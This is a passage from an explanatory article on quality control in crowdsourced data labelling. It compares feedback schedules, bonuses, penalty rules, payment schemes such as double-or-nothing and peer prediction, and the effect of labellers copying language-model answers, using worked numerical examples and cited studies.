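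Some of the failures probably came from design details. For an image with 14 faces, labellers were guaranteed four cents and could earn up to 56, but they may not have trusted a stranger to pay the rest. When pay varied by image, Mechanical Turk advertised the images separately, and people took the best-paid ones first. In the iterative version, labellers may have confused the job with ordinary verification work and declared images finished too soon. The results show that these remedies can easily go wrong, but a buyer with a better reputation or clearer instructions might have more success.

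### When to schedule the checks

After each check, labellers saw how many faces they had missed, how many boxes matched no face, and the overlap score for each correct box. The screen also showed the true boxes beside their own. They couldn't revise their answer.

The researchers compared three schedules for these checks. The first put them all at the start, and the second was the regular schedule of one task in five. The third followed the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, so checks came at tasks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34. After the fiftieth task, the rate settled at one in twenty. This schedule would give a labeller plenty of feedback while learning and occasional reminders later. Someone who completed 100 tasks would see about 11 checks, compared with 20 on the regular schedule, and someone who completed 1,000 would see about 55, compared with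 200.

In all three versions, the researchers warned labellers that poor results on the checks could exclude them from future tasks. A fourth version kept the regular schedule but replaced the warning with an offer: labellers who stayed above a set accuracy would get a bonus worth half the normal pay for an image.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.7 |
| Regular, with bonus | 74.7 |
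| Checks only at the start | 75.5 |
| Regular | 75.5 |
| Fibonacci | 75.7 |
| Improved | 79.3 |

The three schedules had almost the same average score, and the bonus did not differ significantly from the warning. To look for changes over time, the researchers divided the answers into three stages by order of completion. Scores fell in the later stages for the baseline and for the version with checks only at the start, but stayed level when checks continued throughout. If feedback worked only by teaching people how to draw boxes, the benefit of early checks should have lasted, so the later checks probably helped by reminding people to take care.

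The evidence for this decline is a graph, and the researchers reported no statistical test of it. They also didn't track each person separately, so a change in who was working could have produced the same pattern. Hata and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable over much longer periods of simpler image work, so people don't always need reminders to stay accurate.

The improved version kept the Fibonacci schedule and added a banner showing each labeller's running score and quality tier. It also added two thresholds that determined whether a labeller earned a bonus. Labellers who failed a check now got another check as their next task, and this continued until they passed one or were blocked. The system blocked them if they failed three in a row and their average was below the minimum.

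This version scored 79.3, which is 5.6 points (about 7.5%) above the baseline. Most of the improvement came on the images with the most faces. This version also scored 3.8 points (about 5%) higher than regular visible gold. The paper gives the second percentage as 5.7%, which doesn't match its own averages.

### How much of the gain came from feedback

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Even regular visible gold came with a warning about future work, which the baseline didn't have, so the warning may explain some of its 1.8-point gain. The improved version changed the display, the bonuses, the number of checks and the rule for blocking people at once, and the researchers ran it after the other versions. This may not matter to a buyer who adopts the whole package, but if most of the improvement comes from blocking people, detailed feedback may not be worth the check items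 it exposes.

Blocking could easily account for much of the improvement. The researchers added it because a handful of people had ignored the feedback and kept producing poor work. If such people supplied a tenth of the answers under regular visible gold, with an average score of 40, removing them would raise the overall average from 75.5 to 79.4 without anyone improving. The larger gains on crowded images also fit this explanation, because careless people probably miss the most faces there.

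Labellers could also quit on their own, and many in the visible gold versions did so after only a few tasks. The researchers regard this as a good sign, since some people seem to have left when they met the quality checks. However, it also means the average covers a different group from the one that started. Those who stayed spent no more time on each task than the baseline group (168 seconds versus 183), which is a little surprising if the feedback mainly made them more careful.

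Chance could also explain the smaller differences. The significance tests compared submitted images, although many came from the same people, and two groups of two dozen labellers can differ just because of who is in them. The task-splitting results suggest how large such differences might be. Dots from the answer key should be at least as good as dots from other labellers, but the version that used them scored 4.2 points lower. That gap is more than twice the gain from regular visible gold.

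A cleaner test would randomly divide labellers into two groups with the same checks, pay, warnings and removal rules, and show only one group its results. Both groups would also answer some hidden checks that nobody had seen before, so the buyer could compare their accuracy. The analysis would include everyone who started, or compare each person's later work with their earlier work.

### What labellers learn from the answers

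Labellers also learn from visible gold which answers to expect. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* with 255 people who judged whether products matched a shopper's search. Labellers first had to complete 20 training items. After that, one item in five was a training item, and anyone who got it wrong saw an explanation. The researchers randomly divided people into five groups and varied the mix of answers in the training items between groups. In the real work, about 83% of the results were "not matching".

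| "Not matching" share of training items | Average individual accuracy | Share of "not matching" results that labellers identified |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% |

People were more accurate when the training items resembled the real work, partly because they had learned to give the common answer more often. Someone who answered "not matching" every time would have scored about 83%, higher than any group's average.

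A majority vote among the labellers who judged each result was right 87.7% of the time in the group where 47% of training items were "not matching", and 85.0% of the time in the group where 84% were. Individual labellers in the second group were more accurate, but their combined answers were worse. This can happen when labellers tend to make the same mistakes, because a vote cancels out scattered mistakes but not shared ones.

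Le and colleagues recommend an even mix of training answers for this reason, but their evidence for it is weak. The percentages they give imply a test set of 600 results, so the two votes differed on only about 16. Only 17 to 37 people in each group passed the training, and the researchers reported no significance tests. The steady rise in the table is better evidence that labellers are influenced by the mix of answers they see.

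For a buyer looking for rare harmful content, an even mix of harmful and harmless items in visible gold would probably lead labellers to flag more of both. This is usually worthwhile if a second person will review everything flagged.

Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase (2015), in *Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, compared feedback with prior training among 1,200 people doing four kinds of short task. Some saw a correction whenever they answered wrongly, some had to complete training before starting, and some had no training. Training improved performance by up to 5% and cut the time people took by up to 41%.

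These are the largest effects, so the typical ones were presumably smaller. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* notes that every question in the first group was a check, so people got far more feedback than a real job could offer. Training also drove out some malicious workers, which is useful but is a separate effect from workers learning the task. The time saved may matter more to many buyers than the modest gain in quality, because it lowers the cost of every later label.

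A buyer can teach labellers without using up any check items by showing them good examples first. *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared five ways to train people for complicated web searches, and examples from experts worked best on nearly every measure. But examples can't show what a particular labeller has misunderstood, so it makes sense to start with them and use visible gold for the mistakes that remain.

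All of these methods teach mistakes as readily as correct rules. A visible check with a wrong answer pushes every labeller who sees it towards the same error. The problem is subtler in preference work, where a buyer may "correct" people for choosing the other of two good answers. This trains them to predict the buyer's taste, so their labels look more consistent but reflect people's own preferences less accurately.

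### Scores, leaderboards and feedback that backfires

Showing labellers only their accuracy score may do little to improve it. In *A Little Competition Never Hurt Anyone's Relevance Assessments* (Jin, Carman and Xie, 2016), people graded web pages as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to a search. After every five pages, one group saw their own accuracy and the group's average. They were right 43.2% of the time, compared with 45.4% for people who saw no feedback, a difference that was not statistically significant. The task was hard, as both scores were not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The feedback didn't show which answers were wrong, so labellers had little to learn from. In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, people who saw their rating were also no more accurate than those who didn't.

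Other groups saw a leaderboard, which ranked everyone under anonymous names. A new labeller could have reached the top by getting five pages right and then stopping, so the score counted each person as if they had also answered five extra questions at the guessing rate:

score = (right answers + 5/3) / (answers + 5)

Five right answers out of five therefore gave a score of 67%, and 80 out of 100 gave 78%. People who saw this leaderboard were right 47.9% of the time, but their gain over the control group was not significant either.

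In a second experiment, the researchers offered $1 to each of the ten best labellers. People who were offered the prize but couldn't see their rank got 42.6% right, compared with 42.2% for those who had no prize or leaderboard. People with both the prize and a leaderboard of total correct answers got 46.9% right, though the differences between individual groups were again not significant.

The third experiment combined the prize with check items that removed poor performers. Accuracy was 54.8% with a leaderboard and 52.5% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with about twice as many people, accuracy was 52.9% with the leaderboard and 51.2% without, which was significant. The small improvement across several groups suggests that competition for a prize can help a little. But Jin and colleagues knew the true answer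 for every page and used it to keep the rankings accurate. A buyer who knows the answer to only one item in ten would have much noisier rankings, and luck would decide many of the prizes.

Feedback can also make people perform worse. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results from earlier research. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but in more than a third of cases it lowered it. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback helps less the more it draws people's attention away from the task and towards themselves.

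If that theory is right, showing labellers the face they missed should work better than telling them they rank 31st out of 40. People who saw only their score were less accurate, which fits the theory but may have been chance. The face-labelling experiment fits less well, because its best version showed labellers their score and tier at the top of every screen. That version also included detailed corrections and a financial incentive, so a score may help when people can see how to raise it and have a reason to try.

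### Feedback from people

Much of the work that buyers now need, such as writing difficult questions or long conversations, has no answer key, so somebody has to judge it. The cheapest person to ask is the labeller. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which people wrote product reviews. People who assessed their own reviews wrote better ones, as did people who got an outside assessment. Those with an outside assessment also revised more.

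Nangia and colleagues got a less encouraging result for self-assessment. They asked people to write multiple-choice questions about a passage, aiming for ones that humans could answer but language models could not. One group also had to explain each question and say what made it hard. Many of them pasted in the same explanation repeatedly or wrote something trivial, and their questions were no harder for models by the main measure. Self-assessment takes effort, so people who are already careless with the task can be careless with the self-assessment too.

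Two other groups had a tutorial, then three rounds of writing with feedback after each. Experts graded the questions in one group, while in the other the best labellers took over most of the grading after the first round. The researchers measured success by how much better people did than the language model RoBERTa, counting only questions where everyone who checked the answers agreed.

| Group | Lead of people over the model |
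|---|---|
| Explanations | 5.5 points |
| No feedback | 7.0 points |
| Feedback from other labellers | 9.7 points |
| Feedback from experts | 13.9 points |

The researchers conclude that feedback from experts works and that feedback from other labellers does not. Expert feedback was clearly better than no feedback, but its 4.2-point advantage over labeller feedback amounts to only about 11 questions out of about 270 in each group.

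The effects of teaching and selection are again hard to separate, because the researchers kept only the better writers after each round. A fifth of those who completed the tutorial reached the final stage. The experts may have taught people to write harder questions, or they may have been better at picking people who already could.

Expert feedback was also expensive. Each round took about 30 minutes of expert time per person, and the finished questions cost $4.23 each including that time, compared with $1.75 without feedback. Most of the extra cost was for training, and the trained writers then worked for the same $1.75 per question. The training may therefore be hard to justify for an order of 1,500 questions and much easier to justify for one of 50,000.

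*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of labellers for about a year. Both groups talked with a chatbot that looks up documents, tried to ask it difficult questions and corrected its answers. Seven labellers worked inside IBM and could message the researchers or meet them on a video call. Another 40 worked for an outside firm and could communicate with the researchers only through an intermediary, who met the researchers once a week.

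The groups began at a similar level. In a pilot, the inside labellers corrected an average of 1.5 answers per conversation and the outside labellers 1.1, and the researchers told both groups that their questions were too easy. In the main task, the averages rose to 7.0 for the inside group and 3.0 for the outside group. Reviewers accepted 87% of the inside group's conversations and 69% of the outside group's. The real difference was larger, because the outside firm had already rejected 309 of its 800 conversations. If the reviewed conversations were typical of the remaining 491, about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both stages.

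The groups' similar start makes it more likely that close feedback helped, but they differed in other ways. The inside labellers earned an hourly wage and spent 60 to 75 minutes on each conversation, while the outside labellers earned a fixed amount for each accepted conversation and spent 30 to 45 minutes. Most of the inside group had at least five years' experience, while most of the outside labellers who answered a survey had under three. The inside labellers also reviewed both groups' work, and they may have preferred work that resembled their own.

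Direct contact also helped the researchers fix their own instructions. The seven inside labellers asked questions that showed where the instructions were confusing, and the same confusion explained many of the faults in the outside group's work. The 40 outside labellers had never commented on the training material. The researchers used what they learned from the inside group to rewrite the outside group's guidelines and video tutorials.

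## Pay, penalties and the decision to work carefully

Feedback helps labellers who want to do well but don't know how. Those who could do well but would rather finish quickly need an incentive to work carefully, so buyers usually offer a bonus or threaten to remove them. The size of the reward or penalty needed depends on how much effort careful work takes and how reliably the checks detect it.

### How large a bonus has to be

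Suppose a labeller gets 70% of items right when working quickly and 95% when working carefully. Care costs $5 of effort per batch, meaning that the labeller would need an extra $5 to put up with it. The buyer pays a bonus B if at least nine out of ten checks are right. A quick worker passes about 15% of the time and a careful one about 91%, so care is worthwhile only if

(0.914 − 0.149) × B > $5

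The bonus must therefore exceed about $6.54. If it is $6, the labeller does better on average by working quickly and hoping to pass.

| Right answers needed out of 10 | Careful labeller passes | Quick labeller passes | Smallest bonus that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.9% | 65% | $14.31 |
| 8 | 99% | 38% | $8.25 |
| 9 | 91% | 15% | $6.54 |
| 10 | 60% | 3% | $8.76 |

The bonus is expensive if the pass mark is so low that quick workers often earn it, or if it requires a perfect score, which careful workers often miss. Using 20 checks with a pass mark of 18 would reduce the minimum to $5.62. More checks can bring it closer to $5 but never below, since the labeller still has to make the effort.

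The threat of removal works the same way. If keeping the job is worth more than $6.54 to the labeller, the risk of losing it gives them as much reason to work carefully as the bonus does. This may be why a bonus and a warning produced similar scores in the face-labelling experiment.

The size of the bonus also depends on how much care improves accuracy. If care raised accuracy only from 70% to 75%, the bonus would have to be nearly $53, and buyers would do better to spend the money on training or more skilled people.

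### Recognisable checks and dislike of risk

Suppose the batch has 100 items, including the ten checks, and care costs 5 cents an item. A labeller who recognises every check can take care over those ten for 50 cents and rush the other 90. Their chance of passing is still 91%, so no bonus gives them a reason to work carefully on the rest. If they recognise only five of the checks, taking care over just those five costs 25 cents and gives them a 44% chance of passing. The bonus must then exceed $10.09 to make care over the whole batch worthwhile, so a leak of half the checks raises the necessary bonus by more than half.

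These figures assume that the labeller values a 50% chance of $10 as much as a certain $5. Many people are risk-averse and would prefer the certain $5. A simple model of this is that the benefit of money grows with its square root. If such a labeller has $10 of guaranteed pay and would work carefully for a certain extra $5, the bonus has to be at least $6.74, or at least $8.55 if there is no guaranteed pay. A bonus therefore works better as an addition to reasonable base pay than as a replacement for it.

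### Why effort settles near the pass mark

Labellers can usually choose any level of care, not just "quick" or "careful". Liu, Cai and colleagues model this as a game in which the buyer moves first by announcing the base pay, the bonus and the test. The labeller then chooses a level of commitment θ, which the buyer can't see. The labeller's benefit is G(w) − E(θ), where G(w) is how much the labeller values the payment w, and E(θ) is the effort. The buyer's benefit is the value of the data minus the payment.

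Two constraints limit what the buyer can offer. Individual rationality means that the labeller must expect to do at least as well by accepting the job as by refusing it. Incentive compatibility means that the labeller chooses whichever θ gives the highest expected benefit under the contract, so the buyer gets careful work only if it is the labeller's best choice. In the worked example, incentive compatibility requires the $6.54 bonus. A careful labeller expects $5.98 from the bonus, which covers the effort and leaves 98 cents. Individual rationality requires the base pay plus those 98 cents to be worth the labeller's time.

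If a labeller stays at 95% accuracy and the pass mark is 90%, the chance of failing through bad luck falls exponentially as the buyer adds checks. But the labeller can respond to the extra checks by changing how accurately they work. Suppose that working at accuracy p costs the labeller 80(p − 0.7)² dollars, which is nothing at 70% and $5 at 95%, and that the bonus is $10.

| Checks | Labeller's best accuracy | Chance of failing | Chance of failing at a constant 95% |
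|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.6% | 17% | 9% |
| 100 | 94.0% | 4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 92.0% | 1% | Practically zero |

Going from 10 to 100 checks makes this labeller slightly more careful, because extra care now raises the chance of earning the bonus by more. With 1,000 checks, the result is so predictable that the labeller can safely take less care. The chance of failing still falls, but much more slowly than it would if the labeller's effort were fixed.

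The main theorem of Liu, Cai and colleagues describes this slower fall. Let Ψ be 1 if the labeller passes and 0 if they fail, and let n be the number of checks. The buyer can design a test and bonus that make the labeller choose the target level of commitment, with

Var(Ψ) = O(1/√(n log n))

The variance of the result therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(n log n), apart from a constant factor, where n is the number of checks. The researchers also construct a case in which no test and bonus can make it shrink faster. Going from 100 to 10,000 checks divides that bound by only about 14.

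An earlier proof by Liu, Wang and colleagues shows where the rate comes from when checks are simply right or wrong. A little extra care has the largest effect on the chance of passing when the labeller is close to the pass mark. On a graph, this gain forms a bell curve centred near the mark, and the curve gets taller and narrower as n grows. The labeller adds care until the gain from a little more is no longer worth the effort. That point is about √(log n / n) above the mark, so it moves closer to the mark as n grows. The remaining chance of failure is proportional to 1/√(n log n).

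The variance matters to the buyer because risk-averse labellers want extra pay if their earnings depend on luck. If the buyer pays a bonus for reaching a pass mark, its loss from not being able to observe effort directly shrinks at the same slow rate.

This result depends on several assumptions. If labellers could choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, they couldn't ease off slightly, and the loss would shrink exponentially. If they didn't mind risk, a single check would be enough in theory, because the buyer could attach a large enough bonus to it. The model also assumes that each improvement takes at least as much effort as the last. Finally, it assumes that labellers know how their effort affects their chance of passing, which is doubtful for people doing a short job for a stranger. The labellers studied by Hata and colleagues did not ease off towards a low pass mark, though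 the checks they faced were very easy.

### Paying for each correct check

Liu, Wang and colleagues found that when there are many checks, a buyer does better if pay rises in proportion to the score. The buyer's loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and they prove that no other form of contract makes it shrink faster. Going from 100 to 10,000 checks would divide the loss by 100, compared with 14 under the other scheme. These rates leave out constant factors, so they don't show which scheme is better with only ten checks.

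In the worked example, paying $2 for each correct check would be just enough to cover the $5 of effort that careful work takes. Over ten checks, a careful labeller would earn $19 on average and a quick one $14. If the buyer had planned to pay a careful labeller $20 in total, only $1 of that would be guaranteed, compared with about $14 under the bonus scheme. But a careful labeller's pay would vary less from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of $1.38 instead of $1.83, because one unlucky mistake would lose them $2 rather than the whole bonus.

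The quality of the checks matters as much as their number. In this model, a labeller who reads a share η of the items properly gets a check right with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how clear the check is. The information from one check is

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

and in both contracts the loss depends on I times n. If c is 1, a fully careful labeller is always right, and if c is 0.5, they are right only 75% of the time. For someone who reads 80% of the items, the clear check provides about nine times as much information as the ambiguous one. It is therefore usually better to spend an expert's time on making ten clear checks than on making fifty doubtful ones.

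### Double or nothing

Pay can also encourage labellers to admit when they don't know an answer. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) add an "I'm not sure" button. The buyer chooses a threshold T, the lowest confidence at which a labeller should answer. Each correct answer to a check item multiplies the bonus by 1/T, a skipped item leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero.

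With a threshold of 50%, three checks and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with every right answer. If a labeller is 70% sure, answering multiplies the expected bonus by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so it is better to answer. If they are 40% sure, answering multiplies it by 0.8, so it is better to skip. They don't know which items are checks, so they should follow this rule on every item.

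Losing everything for one mistake seems harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that it follows from a weak requirement, which they call "no free lunch". It says only that labellers get the minimum payment if every check they attempt is wrong. To make people answer above the threshold and skip below it, the scheme must leave them indifferent when their confidence is exactly T:

T × pay if right + (1 − T) × pay if wrong = pay if skipped

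Suppose a labeller gets one check wrong and skips the others. Under no free lunch, the bonus is zero. If the labeller also answers one of the skipped checks, the equation requires the average of the two possible payments, weighted by T, to be zero too. Payments can't be negative, so both must be zero. Repeating this step for the other checks shows that any wrong answer must reduce the bonus to zero, however many others are right. With "pay if wrong" at zero, the equation also implies that each right answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T. This is therefore the only scheme that satisfies both requirements.

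The multiplicative scheme also pays very little to people who guess. An additive scheme with the same 80-cent maximum might pay an equal share for each correct check and half a share for each skip. Someone who guesses on two-option items would earn 40 cents on average under that scheme, no matter how many checks there are. Under the multiplicative scheme, they would earn an average of 10 cents with three checks and less than a tenth of a cent with ten.

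Careful labellers can also lose an all-or-nothing bonus. Someone who answers ten checks with 95% accuracy has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake and losing it. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a labeller who answers all ten checks correctly also has a 40% chance of losing the bonus.

Risk aversion makes the scheme harsher. Shah and Zhou give a version for risk-averse labellers, but the buyer has to know how those labellers value money. With the square-root rule used earlier, the bonus would have to quadruple with each right answer to persuade someone to answer at 50% confidence. It would have to start at 1.25 cents to reach the same 80-cent maximum.

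Another version of the scheme lets labellers say how sure they are. In a task that asked whether photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge, an answer marked "absolutely sure" raised the bonus by 50% if it was right and wiped it out if it was wrong. An answer marked "moderately sure" raised the bonus by 40% if right and halved it if wrong. With these figures, labellers should skip a question when they are less than about 56% confident and choose "absolutely sure" above about 83%. This version is more forgiving and tells the buyer more about each answer.

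Shah and Zhou tested both versions on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, such as identifying dog breeds and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 people worked under each version and 35 worked under an ordinary scheme that paid a fixed amount per correct check. Under the new schemes, people made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the total cost was similar or lower. Because skipping left fewer answers, they also compared majority votes in the five multiple-choice tasks. The majority votes usually had fewer errors under the version with a skip button, often half as many or less.

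The ordinary scheme had no skip button, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the button from that of the payment rule. The button may account for much of the difference between the schemes. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and don't expect people to understand a new payment rule fully after a few short tasks. A buyer could start by adding the button with a gentler payment rule. The labels will then cover fewer hard items, though, so someone else may have to label the skipped ones.

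### Random checks or agreement with others

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue that buyers with few check items can need fewer expert checks if they pay labellers only for agreeing with the expert than if they pay them for agreeing with one another and use expert checks as a supplement. Their main example is a large class in which students grade one another's essays and teaching assistants can regrade only some of them.

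Peer prediction rewards a student according to how their grades relate to other students' grades. If everyone else reads carefully, careful reading is usually the best way to match them. But students can also match one another by grading on something easy to see, such as an essay's length. This takes almost no effort and can produce better agreement than careful reading, since careful readers sometimes differ. Later forms of peer prediction make honest grading the most rewarding option, but they assume that students have no other shared information to use. Gao and colleagues prove that when students do have such information, no method based only on their reports can guarantee that honest grading is the most rewarding option, unless the method's designer already knows how the reports should be distributed.

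The alternative is to check a random share of grades against an expert's and pay a fixed amount for the rest. Other students' answers then don't affect anyone's pay. The smallest share p that makes careful work worthwhile is

p = cost of effort / (expected reward for careful work when checked − expected reward for careless work when checked)

Suppose an item has two possible answers and careful work costs the labeller 6 cents. A careful labeller matches the expert 90% of the time, and one who uses the easy shared clue matches 50% of the time. If each match on a checked item earns $1, the buyer has to check at least 0.06/(0.90 − 0.50), or 15%, of the items to make careful work worthwhile.

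Suppose the buyer also pays $1 for matching another labeller on the unchecked items. Two careful labellers agree 82% of the time if their errors are independent, while two who use the clue always agree. The checks now have to offset the lost matching pay as well as the effort of careful work. The buyer has to check about 41% of the items for labellers to be as well off when they all work carefully as when they all use the clue. If everyone else uses the clue, the buyer has to check about 62% before a single labeller gains by working carefully instead.

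Gao and colleagues prove that random checking alone never needs a higher share of checks than the combined method, for every type of peer prediction they knew of that works without advance knowledge of how answers are distributed. Some of the proofs need a further technical condition on the scoring rule. The result also depends on their requirement that honest work be at least as rewarding for everyone as any coordinated alternative. Labellers who are strangers doing one short job may never settle on a shared clue, so peer prediction could work with fewer checks or none. Students in the same class, or labellers who all consult the same language model, could settle on one more easily. Some newer forms of peer prediction try to address shared use of a language model.

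The theory also assumes that rewards cost the organiser nothing, as with grades or points. In the example, doubling the reward for a match to $2 would halve the necessary share of checks to 7.5%. A teacher can do this freely, but a company that pays in cash has to balance larger rewards against more expert time.

Experiments on peer prediction have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three in which people reported honestly and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk. According to the researchers' account in Boing Boing, *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the two best schemes were penalising people for disagreeing with others and rewarding them for predicting others' answers. Each added almost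 half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08. Social incentives had no measurable effect. Agreement-based pay can therefore help with unconnected workers, but this is weak evidence about a permanent workforce with its own chat groups.

### Experiments with higher pay and bonuses

Paying everyone more doesn't necessarily produce better work. Mason and Watts (2009) paid people different fixed amounts to put traffic-camera images in order. Higher pay led them to do more tasks but not to do them better. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, Watts used the results to question the belief that bigger financial rewards lead to better work. But pay in the experiment did not depend on quality, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a bonus for accurate answers.

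In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues tested a bonus for good work with 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk. Each proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone earned 50 cents, and some were offered another dollar if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Those offered the bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who weren't.

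People who got the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more mistakes. This seems to contradict Mason and Watts, but Ho and colleagues think that people already treat ordinary pay as conditional. If a buyer on Mechanical Turk rejects poor work, the worker loses the payment and their approval rating falls, so higher pay gives them more to lose. Some participants were told they would be paid if they found just one mistake. Among those with no bonus, this guarantee reduced the number of mistakes found by 1.5. Mason and Watts gave clearer instructions, so their participants may have worried less about rejection.

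Ho and colleagues represent the worker's choice of quality q as maximising

base pay × P(base | q) + bonus × P(bonus | q) − cost of q

where the probabilities are the worker's own beliefs. This differs from the usual model because even the base payment is uncertain. The bonus was also cheaper than paying everyone more, at an average of $0.97 per person compared with $1.50.

The size of the bonus mattered more than the pass mark. A 5-cent bonus made little or no difference, while each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. Pass marks of 25% and 75% produced similar gains, although the gain at 25% was not quite statistically significant. A pass mark of 100% produced no clear gain, perhaps because some people thought they couldn't reach it. These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Shaw and colleagues offered bonuses of only 3 cents on a base of 30 cents. Another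 study compared bonuses of 4 to 32 cents on a base of 1 cent and found no difference between them, but even its smallest bonus was four times the base pay, and it had no group without a bonus.

Bonuses worked in only two of the four tasks that Ho and colleagues tried:

| Task | Effect of the bonus | Did people who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | More mistakes found | Yes |
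| Spotting differences between images | More correct answers | Yes |
| Transcribing handwriting | No significant effect | No |
| Transcribing accented speech | No significant effect | No |

People transcribing handwriting were already 95.2% accurate without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Accuracy on the speech task was only 75.4%, but people probably couldn't make out the difficult words however hard they tried. This matches the earlier calculation in which the bonus has to be very large because care hardly improves accuracy.

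Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay and plotting each person's accuracy against the time they took. If slower people are more accurate, a bonus may help. This test is easy to run, but it can mislead because conscientious people may be both slower and more skilled. Randomly offering the bonus to half the people in the pilot would directly test whether it improves accuracy.

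None of these experiments varied the share of work that the buyer checked, so they don't test the predictions about how many checks are enough. The jobs were also short, and their questions had correct answers. A company that pays for preference labels can measure accuracy only on its clearest items, and a bonus may mainly encourage care on items that look like those.

### What failure costs the labeller

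A missed bonus is a small loss compared with removal. In the worked example, a careful labeller fails about 9% of batches. If a platform treated each failure as proof of cheating and removed the labeller, it would wrongly remove 83% of careful labellers within 20 batches.

Having work rejected in one job can also disqualify a worker from others. Shah and Zhou admitted only people who had completed at least 100 tasks and had at least 95% of their past work approved, so six rejections would exclude someone who had completed exactly 100. A buyer who rejects good work because of a faulty answer key can therefore reduce what the worker earns from other buyers.

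Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the labelling platform Outlier. The user complained that people tried to cheat the system and then objected when they were removed and not paid. Some removed labellers no doubt cheated, but one successful worker can't know how many of the others were careless, and people who pass the test have little reason to notice its faults. With the ten-check test described in an earlier section, nearly two-thirds of those removed were adequate labellers, so a complaint about unfair removal is plausible even when the platform applied its rules correctly.

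Faulty answer keys also weaken the incentive to take care. If the key is wrong for one of the ten checks in the worked example, and every item has two options, the careful labeller's chance of passing falls from 91% to 65% and the quick one's from 15% to 9%. The bonus then has to exceed $8.96 instead of $6.54. Even with a correct key, the bonus has to be at least $8.17 if labellers think there is a one-in-five chance that the buyer will withhold a bonus they have earned.

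An appeals process can therefore save the buyer money as well as protect labellers. If the checks are hidden, a reviewer could look at them on the labeller's behalf, or the platform could reveal only the ones that counted against the labeller and then retire them. Paying for valid work done before a removal, as Neevo promises, limits the damage if the removal was a mistake. But it also gives cheaters less to lose, so the buyer may want to make an exception for clear fraud.

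Buyers have a reason to keep the rules vague. In the proofreading experiment, people who had to find 25% of the mistakes that others had found caught 1.9 more mistakes on average than people who had to find five, although the two targets were nearly the same. They may have worked harder because they didn't know how much was enough. Guaranteeing payment for finding one mistake also made people less careful. Uncertainty about pay can therefore improve work on a short job, but it burdens labellers with extra effort and worry. A buyer can avoid this by setting a clear and demanding standard, such as finding 15 of the 20 mistakes, and paying everyone who meets it.

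## Labellers who use language models

A bonus for correct check items rewards labellers for right answers, even if they haven't read the items. In the earlier worked example, careful work cost the labeller $5 of effort per batch. Suppose a chatbot is as accurate on the checks as a careful labeller, and copying its answers takes 50 cents of effort. Copying then earns the bonus as often as careful work does, so no bonus is large enough to make careful work the better choice.

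Now that labellers can use language models, a passed check may show only that a model can answer the item, not that a person read and understood it. Buyers make this more likely when they choose checks whose answers are certain, because models tend to do well on those. Someone who copies a model's answers could score 95% on the checks and still disagree with careful people on much more than 5% of the ordinary items that call for judgement. Checks selected by a reward model are especially vulnerable, since their answer keys are choices a model was confident about.

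### Correct answers and human opinions

When labellers copy totals from receipts, a correct total is worth the same to the buyer whether a person or a language model produced it, so the checks still measure what the buyer is paying for. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) say in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that model use may matter less in factual work like this but can undermine studies of people's own judgements.

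Even in factual work, copying from a language model makes labellers' errors less independent. If five labellers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. If all five copy the same model, and it is right 80% of the time, the vote is also right 80% of the time, so paying for five labellers gives no more accuracy than paying for one.

When labels are supposed to record people's opinions, a model can give a sensible answer that doesn't match what those people think. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) had 321 people rate the distress in about 1,200 Reddit posts from six communities, including veterans and mothers. They compared models' ratings with those of people from each community. When those people saw little or no distress, the openly downloadable models agreed with them only 31% to 44% of the time,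 mostly because the models rated the distress too high. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to rate these posts too high, while Claude Opus 4 was more conservative. People from outside the community erred about equally in both directions, with 18% of ratings too high and 19% too low.

If labellers had copied most of these models, the dataset would have exaggerated distress. Newer models may exaggerate it less, but the buyer needs real human ratings to find out.

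### How often labellers use models

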